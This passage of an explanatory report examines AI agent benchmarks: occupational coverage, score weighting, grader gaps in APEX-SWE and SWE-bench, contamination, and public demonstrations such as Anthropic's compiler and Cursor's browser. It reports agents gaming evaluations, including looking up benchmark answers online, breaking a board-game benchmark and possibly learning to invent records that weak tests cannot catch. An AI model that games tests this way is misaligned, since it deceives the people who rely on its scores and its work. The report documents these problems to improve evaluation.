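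The share of working hours is probably the most informative figure, because it gives more weight to tasks that occupy more people for longer. It is also the least certain, because O*NET doesn't record how many hours workers spend on each task. Mercor instead used estimates that other researchers derived from a language model.

Whether a study counts examples or occupations also affects which fields seem neglected. Legal work makes up 0.3% of the examples in the study by Wang and colleagues, but Mercor counts five of the seven legal occupations as covered. Both can be true because a few legal tasks can cover most legal occupations, and the two groups also chose different benchmarks. On Mercor's map, computing has the best coverage, with 29 of 36 occupations, compared with 21 of 56 in management and 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners.

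Mercor found that benchmarks are more likely to cover a task if the occupation's total wages are high. Lawyers' tasks, for instance, have good coverage, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks have almost none, even though AI could affect all three occupations to a similar degree. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that economic value has little influence on what researchers test. However, Mercor favored benchmarks with economically valuable tasks and limited the number from each job family, so its selection may explain some of the pattern.

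Mercor acknowledges several reasons its estimates may be too low. Its list omits many benchmarks, and the limit on each job family reduces coverage of software engineering in particular. It also excludes saturated benchmarks, so a task can disappear from the map because agents have become good at it. Low coverage therefore doesn't always mean that nobody has tested the work.

Mercor has a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI developers need more tests. By its own account, Mercor connects experts in hundreds of fields to leading AI labs and pays its experts $4 million a day. According to Sacra's *Mercor turns hiring engine into benchmarking*, its experts can also write benchmarks, grade outputs and produce training data. The map's main finding agrees with the academic study, and Mercor's commercial interest isn't a reason to dismiss it, but the headline figures depend on the choice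 of benchmarks and the five-prompt rule. Mercor checked its model's labels against human experts' labels only on its own benchmarks.

All of these percentages also depend on O*NET's list of tasks being complete. Stanford researchers interviewed workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks missing from O*NET, or about 13 per occupation (EconoTimes, _Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database_, 2026). Adding missing tasks to the list would lower the measured coverage unless benchmarks already tested them.

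### How weights change a score

If benchmarks contain too much programming, a natural remedy is to give each kind of work a weight that matches its share of the economy. Suppose that an imaginary benchmark has 100 tasks, and that the whole economy consists of three kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Benchmark tasks | Share of employment | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 60 | 20% | 90% |
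| Office and finance | 30 | 50% | 60% |
| Management | 10 | 30% | 40% |

If every task counts equally, the agent's score is:

0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%

Weighting by employment gives:

0.2 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 60%

The agent's score has dropped by 16 points, though the agent has not changed. The weights can also change which agent scores higher. A second agent with success rates of 75%, 80% and 50% would score 74% on the original benchmark, slightly below the first agent, but 70% with employment weights, well above it.

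Weighting also affects how much an agent appears to improve. If the first agent learned to solve every software task and improved at nothing else, its unweighted score would rise by six points and its weighted score by only two.

Reweighting makes the score less precise, because the ten management tasks now determine 30% of it. If the tasks are independent, the margin of error grows from about 8 percentage points to about 13. If the benchmark had no management tasks, reweighting could not make up for their absence, because there would be no success rate to multiply. This is currently the case for most of the tasks in O*NET.

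There is also no neutral set of weights. Employment weights give a cashier and a surgeon the same influence, while wage weights favour well-paid work. If a benchmark has no explicit weights, the number of tasks of each kind sets them. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026) gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the weight each. The company says it wants to reflect how people use models today, which is a reasonable aim, but coding's quarter is far more than computing's 7.6% share of employment.

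### The case for testing only the most valuable work

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, rejects the idea of sampling the whole economy. Its benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields:

- software engineering, hardware design and chip design
- cybersecurity, AI alignment and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI)
- biology and materials science
- finance, quantitative trading and law

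Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) deliberately left industries such as government, real estate and insurance out of *GDPx*. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors that can use the best models very profitably, so they consider it a mistake to base a benchmark on GDP shares or O*NET. In a later article, Kan and colleagues add that many tasks already aren't valuable enough to justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, let alone a more expensive successor.

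If a cheap model already handles an insurance form well enough, testing that form does little to distinguish two leading models. Including many such tasks would also make the benchmark saturate sooner. Scores on GDPx still have plenty of room to improve. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12% at its launch in early November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% by late November.

However, this advice applies only to tracking the best models, and whether O*NET is the right basis for a benchmark depends on what the score is for. An economist who wants to estimate how much paid work agents could do needs tasks in proportion to the hours or wages they account for, including dull ones that a cheap model can handle. Leaving out government and insurance would be a serious flaw for that purpose.

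Choosing fields by their expected value also makes the benchmark depend on a forecast. If agents turned out to be most useful in government offices, GDPx scores wouldn't show it, because the test has no tasks from those offices. A broad sample can at least show where a forecast was wrong.

GDPx has gaps even for tracking the best models. At launch, nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, so scores in those fields couldn't distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Kan and colleagues later published a version with partial credit to get more information from these fields. Some models also lose points in cybersecurity, biology and alignment because their safety systems block the work. Their low scores correctly show that a customer can't use them for the task, but the models may still have the ability to do it.

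### Agents' Last Exam and work that O*NET leaves out

A benchmark can also start from O*NET and add to it. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) did this for Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional tasks in 55 fields. They used a language model to select occupations whose main work is digital from all 1,016 O*NET titles, then merged closely related titles, which left 117 occupations. They grouped these by method, subject and type of product into 51 fields, such as manufacturing operations and animation.

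They then added four fields for new kinds of digital work that the official classification doesn't yet include, and extended seven existing ones. To find this newer work, they consulted sources such as plans and reports from US science agencies. This addresses a weakness of occupational catalogues, which can take years to reflect new jobs.

The tasks come from projects that experts had already completed. In one, the agent must use specialised engineering software to simulate how plastic flows into a mould, then report the pressures and times. In another, it must remove a green screen from footage of a bird and match the result to a reference image. Sun and colleagues required outputs that a program can check against a reference, and used a language model as judge only for the minority of tasks that need one.

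Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam on the same grounds. The criticism applies only in part to Agents' Last Exam, because Sun and colleagues did not rank industries by economic size and did look for new work outside the catalogue.

Sun and colleagues also mapped earlier benchmarks onto their 55 fields. GDPval covers 16 of them and SWE-bench covers 5. Their own benchmark covers all 55, but they drew up the list of fields and then collected tasks for each one, so this isn't independent evidence of breadth. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, covers 26 fields, more than GDPval, but few people would conclude that it is closer to professional work. Its questions are relevant to many fields but don't represent the work people in those fields do.

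A benchmark can also cover every field but have few tasks in each. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists 122 public tasks, or about two per field. Business, computing and health have 19 each, but law and education have two each and the social sciences have one. The overall score therefore depends mostly on a few industries.

### The same model at 73.5% and 12%

The results for Claude Opus 5.5 show how much the choice of tasks can matter. APEX-Agents, one of Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, consists of tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that would take a professional several hours. The agent works with documents and other files in Google's office software.

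| Benchmark | Tasks | Opus 5.5's score |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Multi-hour tasks in three professions | 73.5% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Completed projects from 55 digital fields | 43.4% |
| GDPx | Very hard tasks in 11 valuable fields | 12.0% |

None of these benchmarks is a random sample of work. The scores are shares of tasks that the designers selected, partly for their difficulty. Readers therefore can't conclude from the first row that Opus 5.5 can do most professional work, or from the last row that it can do very little.

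Difficulty probably explains more of the gap than the choice of fields does, since APEX-Agents and GDPx both include finance and law. Kan and colleagues wanted problems that the best models rarely solve. Discarding every task that current models solve easily will produce low scores in any field. Nearly every model scored zero on GDPx's legal tasks at launch, but Snorkel AI reports a score of 46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on a separate legal benchmark. Scores for legal work can therefore differ widely depending on the tasks chosen.

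Scoring rules add to the differences between benchmark results. Opus 5.5's 43.4% on Agents' Last Exam counts only the tasks it completed in full. With partial credit, the same runs score 71.6%, close to its score on APEX-Agents. The benchmarks also use different scaffolds, and safety systems may have lowered the GDPx result.

The ranking of models can also change between benchmarks, though the evidence for this is weaker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on APEX-Agents, two points above Opus 5.5, but 8.2% on the launch leaderboard of SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, almost four points below Opus 5.5. Either difference could be due to chance, because Mercor gives margins of error of nearly five points for both models on APEX-Agents, and four points on GDPx amounts to about eight tasks.

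Similarly, Opus 5.5 is ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA but behind it on GDPx, where Opus 5.5 scored 12% at launch and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4% in late November. Kan and colleagues would expect this if everyday professional tasks no longer reveal the full abilities of the best models. But the GDPx gap is only about nine tasks, so we would need more tasks or more models to tell whether the two kinds of benchmark really disagree.

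## What benchmark graders check and miss

A benchmark can give misleading scores even if its tasks are well chosen, for example from O*NET, because a score reflects only the parts of a deliverable that the grader checks. An agent asked to copy a customer list into a database could get full marks for creating a file in the right place, whatever the file contains.

Hua and colleagues want benchmark designers to publish a one-page record that makes such omissions easier to spot. It has four fields:

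- **Represented activity:** the kind of work the benchmark stands for, such as analysis or record-keeping.
- **Tested setting:** the materials, tools and role the agent gets, and the point in the workflow where it starts.
- **Required work product:** what the agent must leave behind for the next person or system, including anything they need in order to check it.
- **Evaluated result:** the parts of that product that the grader checks.

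For the first field, they offer a list of 18 activities. They used software to group similar O*NET task statements, then revised the groups by hand. Labels such as "troubleshooting" are broader than a single task but more specific than "finance" or "health care".

The most useful step is to compare the required work product with the evaluated result. If the grader ignores a requirement, Hua and colleagues ask where the requirement came from. If it came from the task materials or the designers' claims about the benchmark, the omission is an evaluation gap, and the designers should add a check or narrow the claim. If it came only from an analyst's knowledge of how such work is usually done, the omission is a scope boundary. The score is then still valid for what the designers claimed, but it can't support broader conclusions about the work.

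This rule is helpful because a critic can always think of something a benchmark leaves out. But it also lets designers remove some gaps just by claiming less. That is fair to people who read the claims closely, but less helpful to those who see only a benchmark's name and a percentage.

### Three scripts with the wrong data

Hua and colleagues tested their approach on APEX-SWE, a set of software engineering tasks from Mercor. The instructions for one task explicitly require the agent to write a script that uploads users.csv, a file of user records, to a simulated cloud storage service. Six automatic tests check that the script runs and leaves a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right location, but none compares the uploaded records with those in users.csv.

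The researchers ran the official solution and three altered versions of it. One version uploaded five dummy users, another uploaded only the first record, and another scrambled every email address. All four scripts passed all six tests. The researchers then added a single check that compares the uploaded rows with the original file. Only the official solution passed it.

In one part of APEX-SWE, agents connect business and cloud services. A review of the tests for all 25 public tasks in this part found that the tests check all the content the agent should have taken from a source, such as a data file, in 12 tasks, some of it in 10, and none of it in three. In 13 of the 25 tasks, then, an agent could alter unchecked content and still pass.

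In one of these tasks, the agent has to archive tickets from a customer support system. A script can pass all 14 tests without ever contacting the system, by uploading a table with column headings but no rows and reporting that it archived zero tickets.

The gaps are mostly in tasks that produce many records. Of the 12 fully checked tasks, 10 produce a single record or value, while 11 of the other 13 produce a collection. A test for one support ticket is easy to write, but checking a whole archive means working out what every row should contain. Ledgers, client lists and inventories are also collections, so this weakness probably affects tests of office work too.

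Two authors classified the tasks independently and agreed on 21 of the 25. A third later matched the final classification on all 25, but used definitions the team had clarified with these same tasks, so the perfect agreement is weaker evidence that the classification is reliable. The team judged most tasks by reading the test code, and confirmed the problem by running altered scripts on only two.

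The audit shows that bad work can pass, but not how often agents submit it. An agent trying to do the first task would normally upload the real file, since that is easier than inventing users. APEX-SWE scores could therefore be nearly right despite the gaps in grading.

### One GDPval task and one OfficeQA Pro task

Hua and colleagues also filled in their record for one task from GDPval and one from OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark of questions about an archive of US Treasury bulletins.

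| | APEX-SWE | OfficeQA Pro | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Carrying out a procedure, record-keeping | Record-keeping, analysis | Design |
| Required product | A script and the uploaded user records | A number calculated from the correct figures | A tool for assessing the risk of federal grant applicants |
| What graders check | Whether the script runs, and the file's location and format | The final number | The whole deliverable against a professional's, or a list of rubric items |
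| Evaluation gap | Whether the records match the source | The figures and sources behind the number | Two requirements that the rubric misses |

The OfficeQA Pro question requires agents to compare inflation-adjusted defence spending using monthly figures from 1940 and 1953. An agent that remembered the answer, or made two mistakes that cancelled out, would get full credit. The designers say the benchmark tests reasoning grounded in the documents, but a correct answer alone doesn't show that the agent reasoned this way. They could fix this by asking agents to submit the tables and figures they used, and reporting separately how many correct answers had correct support.

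In the GDPval task, a real grants office would also need someone to sign off on the risk assessment and archive it. Neither the request nor OpenAI's claims about GDPval include these steps, so they are outside the task's scope. However, the task's public rubric differs from the request in two ways. It doesn't check whether the tool works for every type of applicant, which the request requires. It also requires a yes/no question on every topic, although the request makes an exception for conflicts of interest, so an agent could lose points for following the instructions.

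An expert who compares whole deliverables could notice both problems, which is an advantage of GDPval's original grading method over a rubric. But Hua and colleagues examined only one task from each of these benchmarks, and other tasks may have better or worse graders.

### Tests that reject good work

Some of SWE-bench's tests also reject correct solutions. OpenAI tried to fix this in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems. It kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became one of the most widely reported benchmarks. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped using the benchmark.

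OpenAI based this decision on an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any faults they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a programmer who fixed the fault but chose another name would fail. In 26 problems, the tests were too broad and covered features that the description left out. In one of these, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. The remaining seven problems had other flaws.

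The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model had trouble with. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the full 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide by a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

SWE-bench's tests can also pass code that the program's maintainers would reject. A maintainer may care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the program, but the tests check only what the code does.

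To see how both kinds of error affect a score, suppose that an agent really succeeds at a share q of tasks. If the grader passes a share a of the failures and rejects a share b of the successes, the agent's score will be:

s = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a

With a = 20% and b = 10%, the scores would be:

| True success rate | Score |
|---|---|
| 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 90% | 83% |

This grader overstates the weakest agent by 11 points and understates the strongest by seven. It also makes progress look slower, since a real improvement of 60 points raises the score by only 42. The ranking stays correct if the error rates are the same for every agent, but it can be wrong if some agents are better at exploiting the grader or have seen the answers.

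Hua and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found that flawed tasks or scoring rules can make agent benchmarks overstate or understate performance by up to 100% in relative terms. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time could therefore score 40%. One of their examples is τ-bench, a customer service benchmark that counted some empty responses as successes. They also wrote a checklist for benchmark designers, and applying it to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced its overestimate by 33%.

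### What agents did to get their scores

An auditor who reads only the tests can miss what agents do. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web use, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They kept all the logs of the agents' behaviour and used a language model to help search the logs from four of the benchmarks.

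The search found agents that looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and took the answer from there. It also found agents that used the wrong credit card when booking flights. In deployment, a mistake like that could do much more harm than failing to book the flight, but a pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish between the two.

Some problems were in the software around the agents. One scaffold for τ-bench leaked data, which invalidated its results. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they dropped the scaffold from their analysis. AssistantBench's instructions told agents not to guess, so some models refused to answer even when they had found the right information.

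The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may take such shortcuts more or less often, but they still find them. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch AI's board game benchmark.

### Reviews of other benchmarks

In October 2026, Epoch AI began publishing reviews of benchmarks to give people a consistent source of information about their quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in one batch, reviewers rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and didn't have enough information to reach a verdict on four others. SWE-bench Verified is rated "Flawed".

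These numbers are too small to estimate how many benchmarks have serious flaws, and Epoch AI may have chosen well-known benchmarks or ones it already doubted. But the lack of information seems to be a wider problem. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests, including software, model settings and cost. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four papers on older, simpler benchmarks. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models. The averages are rough because Ghaderi did all the scoring alone and in one pass, but the finding about cost is easy to check.

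The missing details can change results considerably. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. If two papers give different scores for the same model and neither describes its scaffold, readers can't tell what caused the difference.

### Why gradable tasks are easy to train on

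Tasks that software can grade are easy to train on with reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because no human has to score the attempts, developers can repeat this as often as their computing budget allows. A benchmark's automatic tests can supply these scores.

ProgramBench gives an agent a program that it can run but not read, along with instructions for using it. The agent has to write new code that behaves the same way, and many small tests then compare the two programs. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which presents a revised set of 50 such tasks, recommends the tasks for training because the tests give detailed feedback even when the new program is only partly right.

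Developers can raise an agent's benchmark score by training it on similar tasks with similar tests, without using the benchmark itself. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to coaching a high school student for the SAT. The student learns some mathematics and vocabulary, but their score improves more than their general education.

Training can also make gaps in a grader more harmful. The six APEX-SWE tests give the same result for five dummy users as for the real records. A model trained on those tests would get no extra reward for copying the real records. If inventing records took fewer steps, the model might learn to do that instead, and its score could go up while the unchecked parts of its work got worse.

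Tasks that need expert judgement are harder to train on because experts are slow and expensive. GDPval originally used expert graders, which gave it some protection against developers training for the benchmark. Replacing the experts with language models makes testing cheaper, but it also gives developers a grader they can use in training.

Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that AI developers know much more clearly how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks.

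### When models have seen the answers

Contamination means a model's training data included the test problems or their solutions. It can make a score more misleading than practice on similar tasks does, because the model may be remembering an answer without having the skill to work it out.

SWE-bench's problems come from popular public code, so contamination is hard to avoid. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* describes OpenAI's test for it, in which GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to question each of three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about every problem. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini gave the exact line numbers of a change when given only the problem's ID.

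GPT-5 had the official solutions and could have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The experiment shows that the models had memorized some of the benchmark, but not how many points this added to their scores.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge from training did raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible because their tests were flawed. One of these, from the web framework Django, requires a new `edit_only` option that the problem description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning noted that Django had added this option around version 4.1, and its solution included it.

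Contamination and bad tests make each other worse. When a test requires a name that nobody could work out from the description, an agent that remembers the original code can pass where an equally skilled agent that doesn't remember it will usually fail. Knowing Django's history helps with work on Django, but it wouldn't help with a company's private code.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* found that 38% of the benchmarks it reviewed reuse existing benchmarks or exams, which makes it more likely that the questions were in models' training data.

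### The cost of secrecy

Keeping the tasks private is the obvious protection against contamination. DeepSWE, for example, has 113 problems from private code. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis adopted it in place of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a successor to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but in July 2026 it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

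Keeping tasks private prevents outsiders from checking them. Hua and colleagues could audit APEX-SWE only because its tests were public, and even then they had to use a copy on another site when the official one returned errors. If Mercor had kept the tests secret, readers couldn't have learned that an empty archive could pass. One compromise is to let an independent auditor see the private tasks, though readers then have to trust the auditor.

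Secret benchmarks also need new tasks, because old ones eventually leak or become too easy. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* expects writing them to become more expensive as agents take on harder work, but thinks people will pay if they care enough about the results.

Evaluators can restrict what an agent can reach during a test to prevent shortcuts. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution. Removing internet access works for bug fixes but would ruin many office tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026) found in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that more than half of GDPval's tasks involve research that relies on the web. About 5% also assume a date that has now passed. One asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is much easier to write once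 the period is over.

Evaluators can catch shortcuts they didn't anticipate by reading the logs, but the logs in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* study came to about 2.5 billion tokens (pieces of words), far more than people could read closely. Using a language model makes the job practical, but the model can miss things or raise false alarms, so people still have to check what it finds. Evaluators then have to decide whether to count a run as a failure, repeat it, or discard the task.

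### The cost of repairs

Repairing a grader often takes little work, such as the single extra check for the APEX-SWE task. The main drawback is that scores from before and after the repair are no longer comparable.

Careful review still left defects in version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on work at a computer's command line. *Every Benchmark is Broken* reports that people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task. Yet the next version fixed 31% of the tasks, and every model's score rose by 6 to 12 points, according to a social media thread summarised in Backlist's *Agentic benchmarks are riddled with defects*.

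Suppose an older agent scored 60% on the original version of a benchmark and a newer agent scored 68% on the repaired version. If the repair alone added 6 to 12 points, the newer agent could be anywhere from two points better to four points worse, even though a graph of both scores would show an eight-point gain.

Repairing a benchmark can also change how models rank. Stanford AI Lab describes corrections to GSM8K, a set of grade school maths questions, that moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. Removing an unfair test tends to raise scores, while adding a missing check lowers them for any agent that had passed with bad work.

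When a benchmark's setup changes, the best way to keep scores comparable is to run the older models again. Scores improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and test environment for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Epoch retested key models and left earlier results out of its default graph. This makes the graph consistent, but retesting costs money and isn't possible once a developer has withdrawn a model.

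It takes less work to keep the old score and add another. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Evaluators can often calculate the second score from runs they already have, but the subset may be small. If APEX-SWE kept only the 12 fully checked tasks out of the 25 in the audit, the margin of error at a score of 50% would grow from about 20 percentage points to about 28. The smaller set would also leave out most of the tasks with many records.

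Expert grading avoids many of these problems, because an expert can accept an unexpected solution and notice a mistake that no rubric anticipated. OpenAI considers it increasingly necessary, even though grading one model on GDPval takes about a year of one person's work. Experts can still miss things, especially in long deliverables, and they may be swayed by appearance. An expert comparing two polished spreadsheets, for example, may prefer the better-looking one without checking every row against the source. Brand and Burnham point out that OpenAI has published little about how it gets graders to judge GDPval deliverables as a paying customer would.

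## What demonstrations have shown, and what inspection found

A demonstration has no fixed grader, so the people who run it are usually the first to report the result. In several well-known cases from 2025 and 2026, outsiders then tried the product or read its code. They mostly found that the original claims were true but supported narrower conclusions than many readers had drawn.

### Anthropic's C compiler

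Carlini's compiler project used Claude Opus 4.6 and took two weeks. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most standard test suites. It could build Linux for three types of processor, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom. Of the earlier models he had tried, Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler could pass large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real programs.

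Claude wrote all the code, and Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. When the agents began breaking old features while adding new ones, he introduced stricter automatic checks. When they reached the Linux kernel, all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, a mature compiler in development since 1987. His software compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in Claude's share of the files. If it failed, the software moved some of the files in Claude's share to GCC and tried again. Different agents could then fix different bugs. Carlini's help took skill, and it depended on having a correct compiler to compare against, which people building something new don't have.

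Carlini published a list of the compiler's limits. The compiler relied on GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs, because Claude's version came to over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. The demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, the programs that turn a compiler's output into machine code and join the pieces, because Claude's were still buggy. The programs Claude's compiler produced were less efficient than those GCC produced with all its optimisations turned off.

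Within hours of the release, a user reported that the compiler couldn't handle "hello world", the short program that beginners write first. On new installations of two common Linux versions, it didn't look in the right folders for two standard files. The report drew over 200 comments, including jokes from programmers that their jobs were safe. But a fault in finding files is weak evidence about whether the compiler can translate C. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a blog post that describes the episode, also reports that the compiler translated all 2,844 C files in a standard version of the kernel without errors.

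The blogger still couldn't finish building the kernel, because linking failed with about 40,000 errors. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carlini, since the two may have used different assemblers and linkers.

The blogger also compiled SQLite with both compilers. Claude's version gave correct answers, but it took over two hours to run a set of operations that GCC's unoptimised version finished in 10 seconds. It was 737 times slower overall, but a single query took up about 98% of its running time, and on everything else it was roughly 10 times slower.

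*CCC vs GCC* attributes the slow query to inefficient code that repeats about a billion times. This can't be the whole explanation, because making every step 10 times slower makes the query only 10 times slower, however many steps there are. GCC's version finished the query in 0.047 seconds, which is far too fast for a billion steps. Claude's version was probably doing much more work, perhaps because of a fault that didn't affect the answers.

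Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the compiler a competent textbook implementation, like the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He thought several design choices seemed aimed at passing the tests, and he expected the compiler to do badly on programs unlike those in its test suite. He found nothing new in it and thought Claude had effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into another programming language. The agents had no internet access, but they had learned from such code in training. The project is therefore better evidence that agents can carry out a large, familiar design than that they can invent a new one.

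### An operating system with its own compiler

A later project removed most of the dependence on GCC, though for a much smaller system. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes how a single agent running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote an operating system and then the compiler, assembler and linker that build it. Monperrus set the goals and answered a few questions but wrote no code. The operating system took 35 minutes, and the tools took another 6.2 hours of the agent's time.

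The new tools needed an existing compiler, so GCC compiled the first version. That version compiled its own source code to produce a second, and the second did the same to produce a third. Monperrus accepted the tools only when the second and third versions were byte-for-byte identical. The second version then built the operating system. This is good evidence that the final programs came from Claude's compiler rather than GCC. It doesn't prove the compiler is correct, because a compiler with a consistent mistake can also reproduce itself.

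The compiler has about 3,100 lines, compared with 100,000 for Carlini's, and handles only the features of C that the project needs. The operating system does one thing at a time and limits each file to 4 kilobytes.

Monperrus published the full log and used ten other agents to list every defect that the first agent had found and fixed. They identified 113 in the system, 45 of which had produced no error message. In one, the compiler misread the code for a backspace as the letter b, so the system deleted a character whenever someone typed a b. The first agent caught this with a test that started the whole machine and compared its output with the expected text. Another 12 defects were in the tests and related tools, and the worst of these caused a test to report success after a failure.

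Only 59 of the 113 defects appear in the notes that accompany the agent's saved changes. Someone who inspected the finished code and those notes, but not the log, would have missed nearly half of what went wrong during the work.

### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried a larger team of agents on a harder product. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. They mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Some agents planned the work, others carried it out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The January 2026 announcement included a video of the browser and a link to the code.

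Two days later, the blogger embedding-shapes tried to compile the code and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that none of the 100 earlier saved versions the blogger checked compiled cleanly either. Cursor had not said which version, if any, produced the video. The blogger suspected that the browser had never worked.

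That suspicion was probably wrong. A week after the criticism, Lin showed the browser loading Wikipedia, CNN and a GitHub page in an interview with Willison, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). Willison found the pages usable but a little slow. Lin explained that he had let agents save code with small errors because requiring every version to compile would have held up thousands of changes an hour. Other agents usually fixed the errors soon afterwards. This explains why many versions failed to compile, but Cursor could still have pointed readers to one that worked.

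Although the browser was described as built "from scratch", the agents had used an existing library for part of the page layout. Lin said in the interview that he had never specified how much they should write themselves. JavaScript, the language behind most interactive web pages, didn't work yet, and an agent had switched it off while others built that part of the browser.

People could stop the agents during a run but not steer them. But Lin had given them the official web standards, and in earlier stages had them compare screenshots of their pages with correct ones. The agents therefore had a detailed description of the product and a way to check their progress, which many software projects lack.

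The code was also hard to maintain. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it in the bottom 5% of systems the company has examined. The company, which sells the software that produces these ratings, estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. It didn't test how well the browser displays web pages.

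Software Improvement Group estimates that the code represents about 110 years of one programmer's work. This figure reflects the amount of code, which is a poor measure of achievement. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how the blogger who had criticised Cursor later built a browser with one agent in three days. It has 20,000 lines and can display pages with ordinary formatting. This isn't a direct comparison, because a person guided that agent and the two browsers may not have the same features, but it suggests that a basic browser doesn't need a million lines.

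### Disagreement about what the projects measured

Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed so sharply about the compiler and the browser because neither project clearly stated what it was measuring. Both were impressive as tests of whether agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but less so as attempts to make software people could use.

Lin told Willison that Cursor never intended the browser to be usable and built it to study how large numbers of agents could work together. Fortune (2026) judged the project by a similar standard and reported that the agents had mostly succeeded. embedding-shapes thought that anyone who announces a browser should at least provide one that compiles and displays a simple page. Both judgements can be right, because one is about the agents' coordination and the other is about the browser itself.

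The criticism fits Cursor better than Anthropic. Carlini wrote that he wanted to find out what models can "just barely achieve", and his list of limits covered most of the serious faults that others later found. But people can easily repeat the claim that Claude wrote a compiler that can build Linux without including the much longer list of limits.

Lin's article also describes two less famous experiments whose usefulness is easier to judge. In one, agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's code from one web framework to another. The result passed the company's early automatic checks but still needed careful review. In the other, an agent made video rendering in an upcoming product 25 times faster, and Cursor accepted the code. A company's decision to put code into its own product is better evidence of usefulness than a video of a browser.

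### Project Vend

Running a shop is more open-ended than writing a compiler, because no test suite can check whether a price or an order was a good decision. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, had already built Vending-Bench, a benchmark in which models run a simulated vending machine business. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic to give a model a similar job with real customers.

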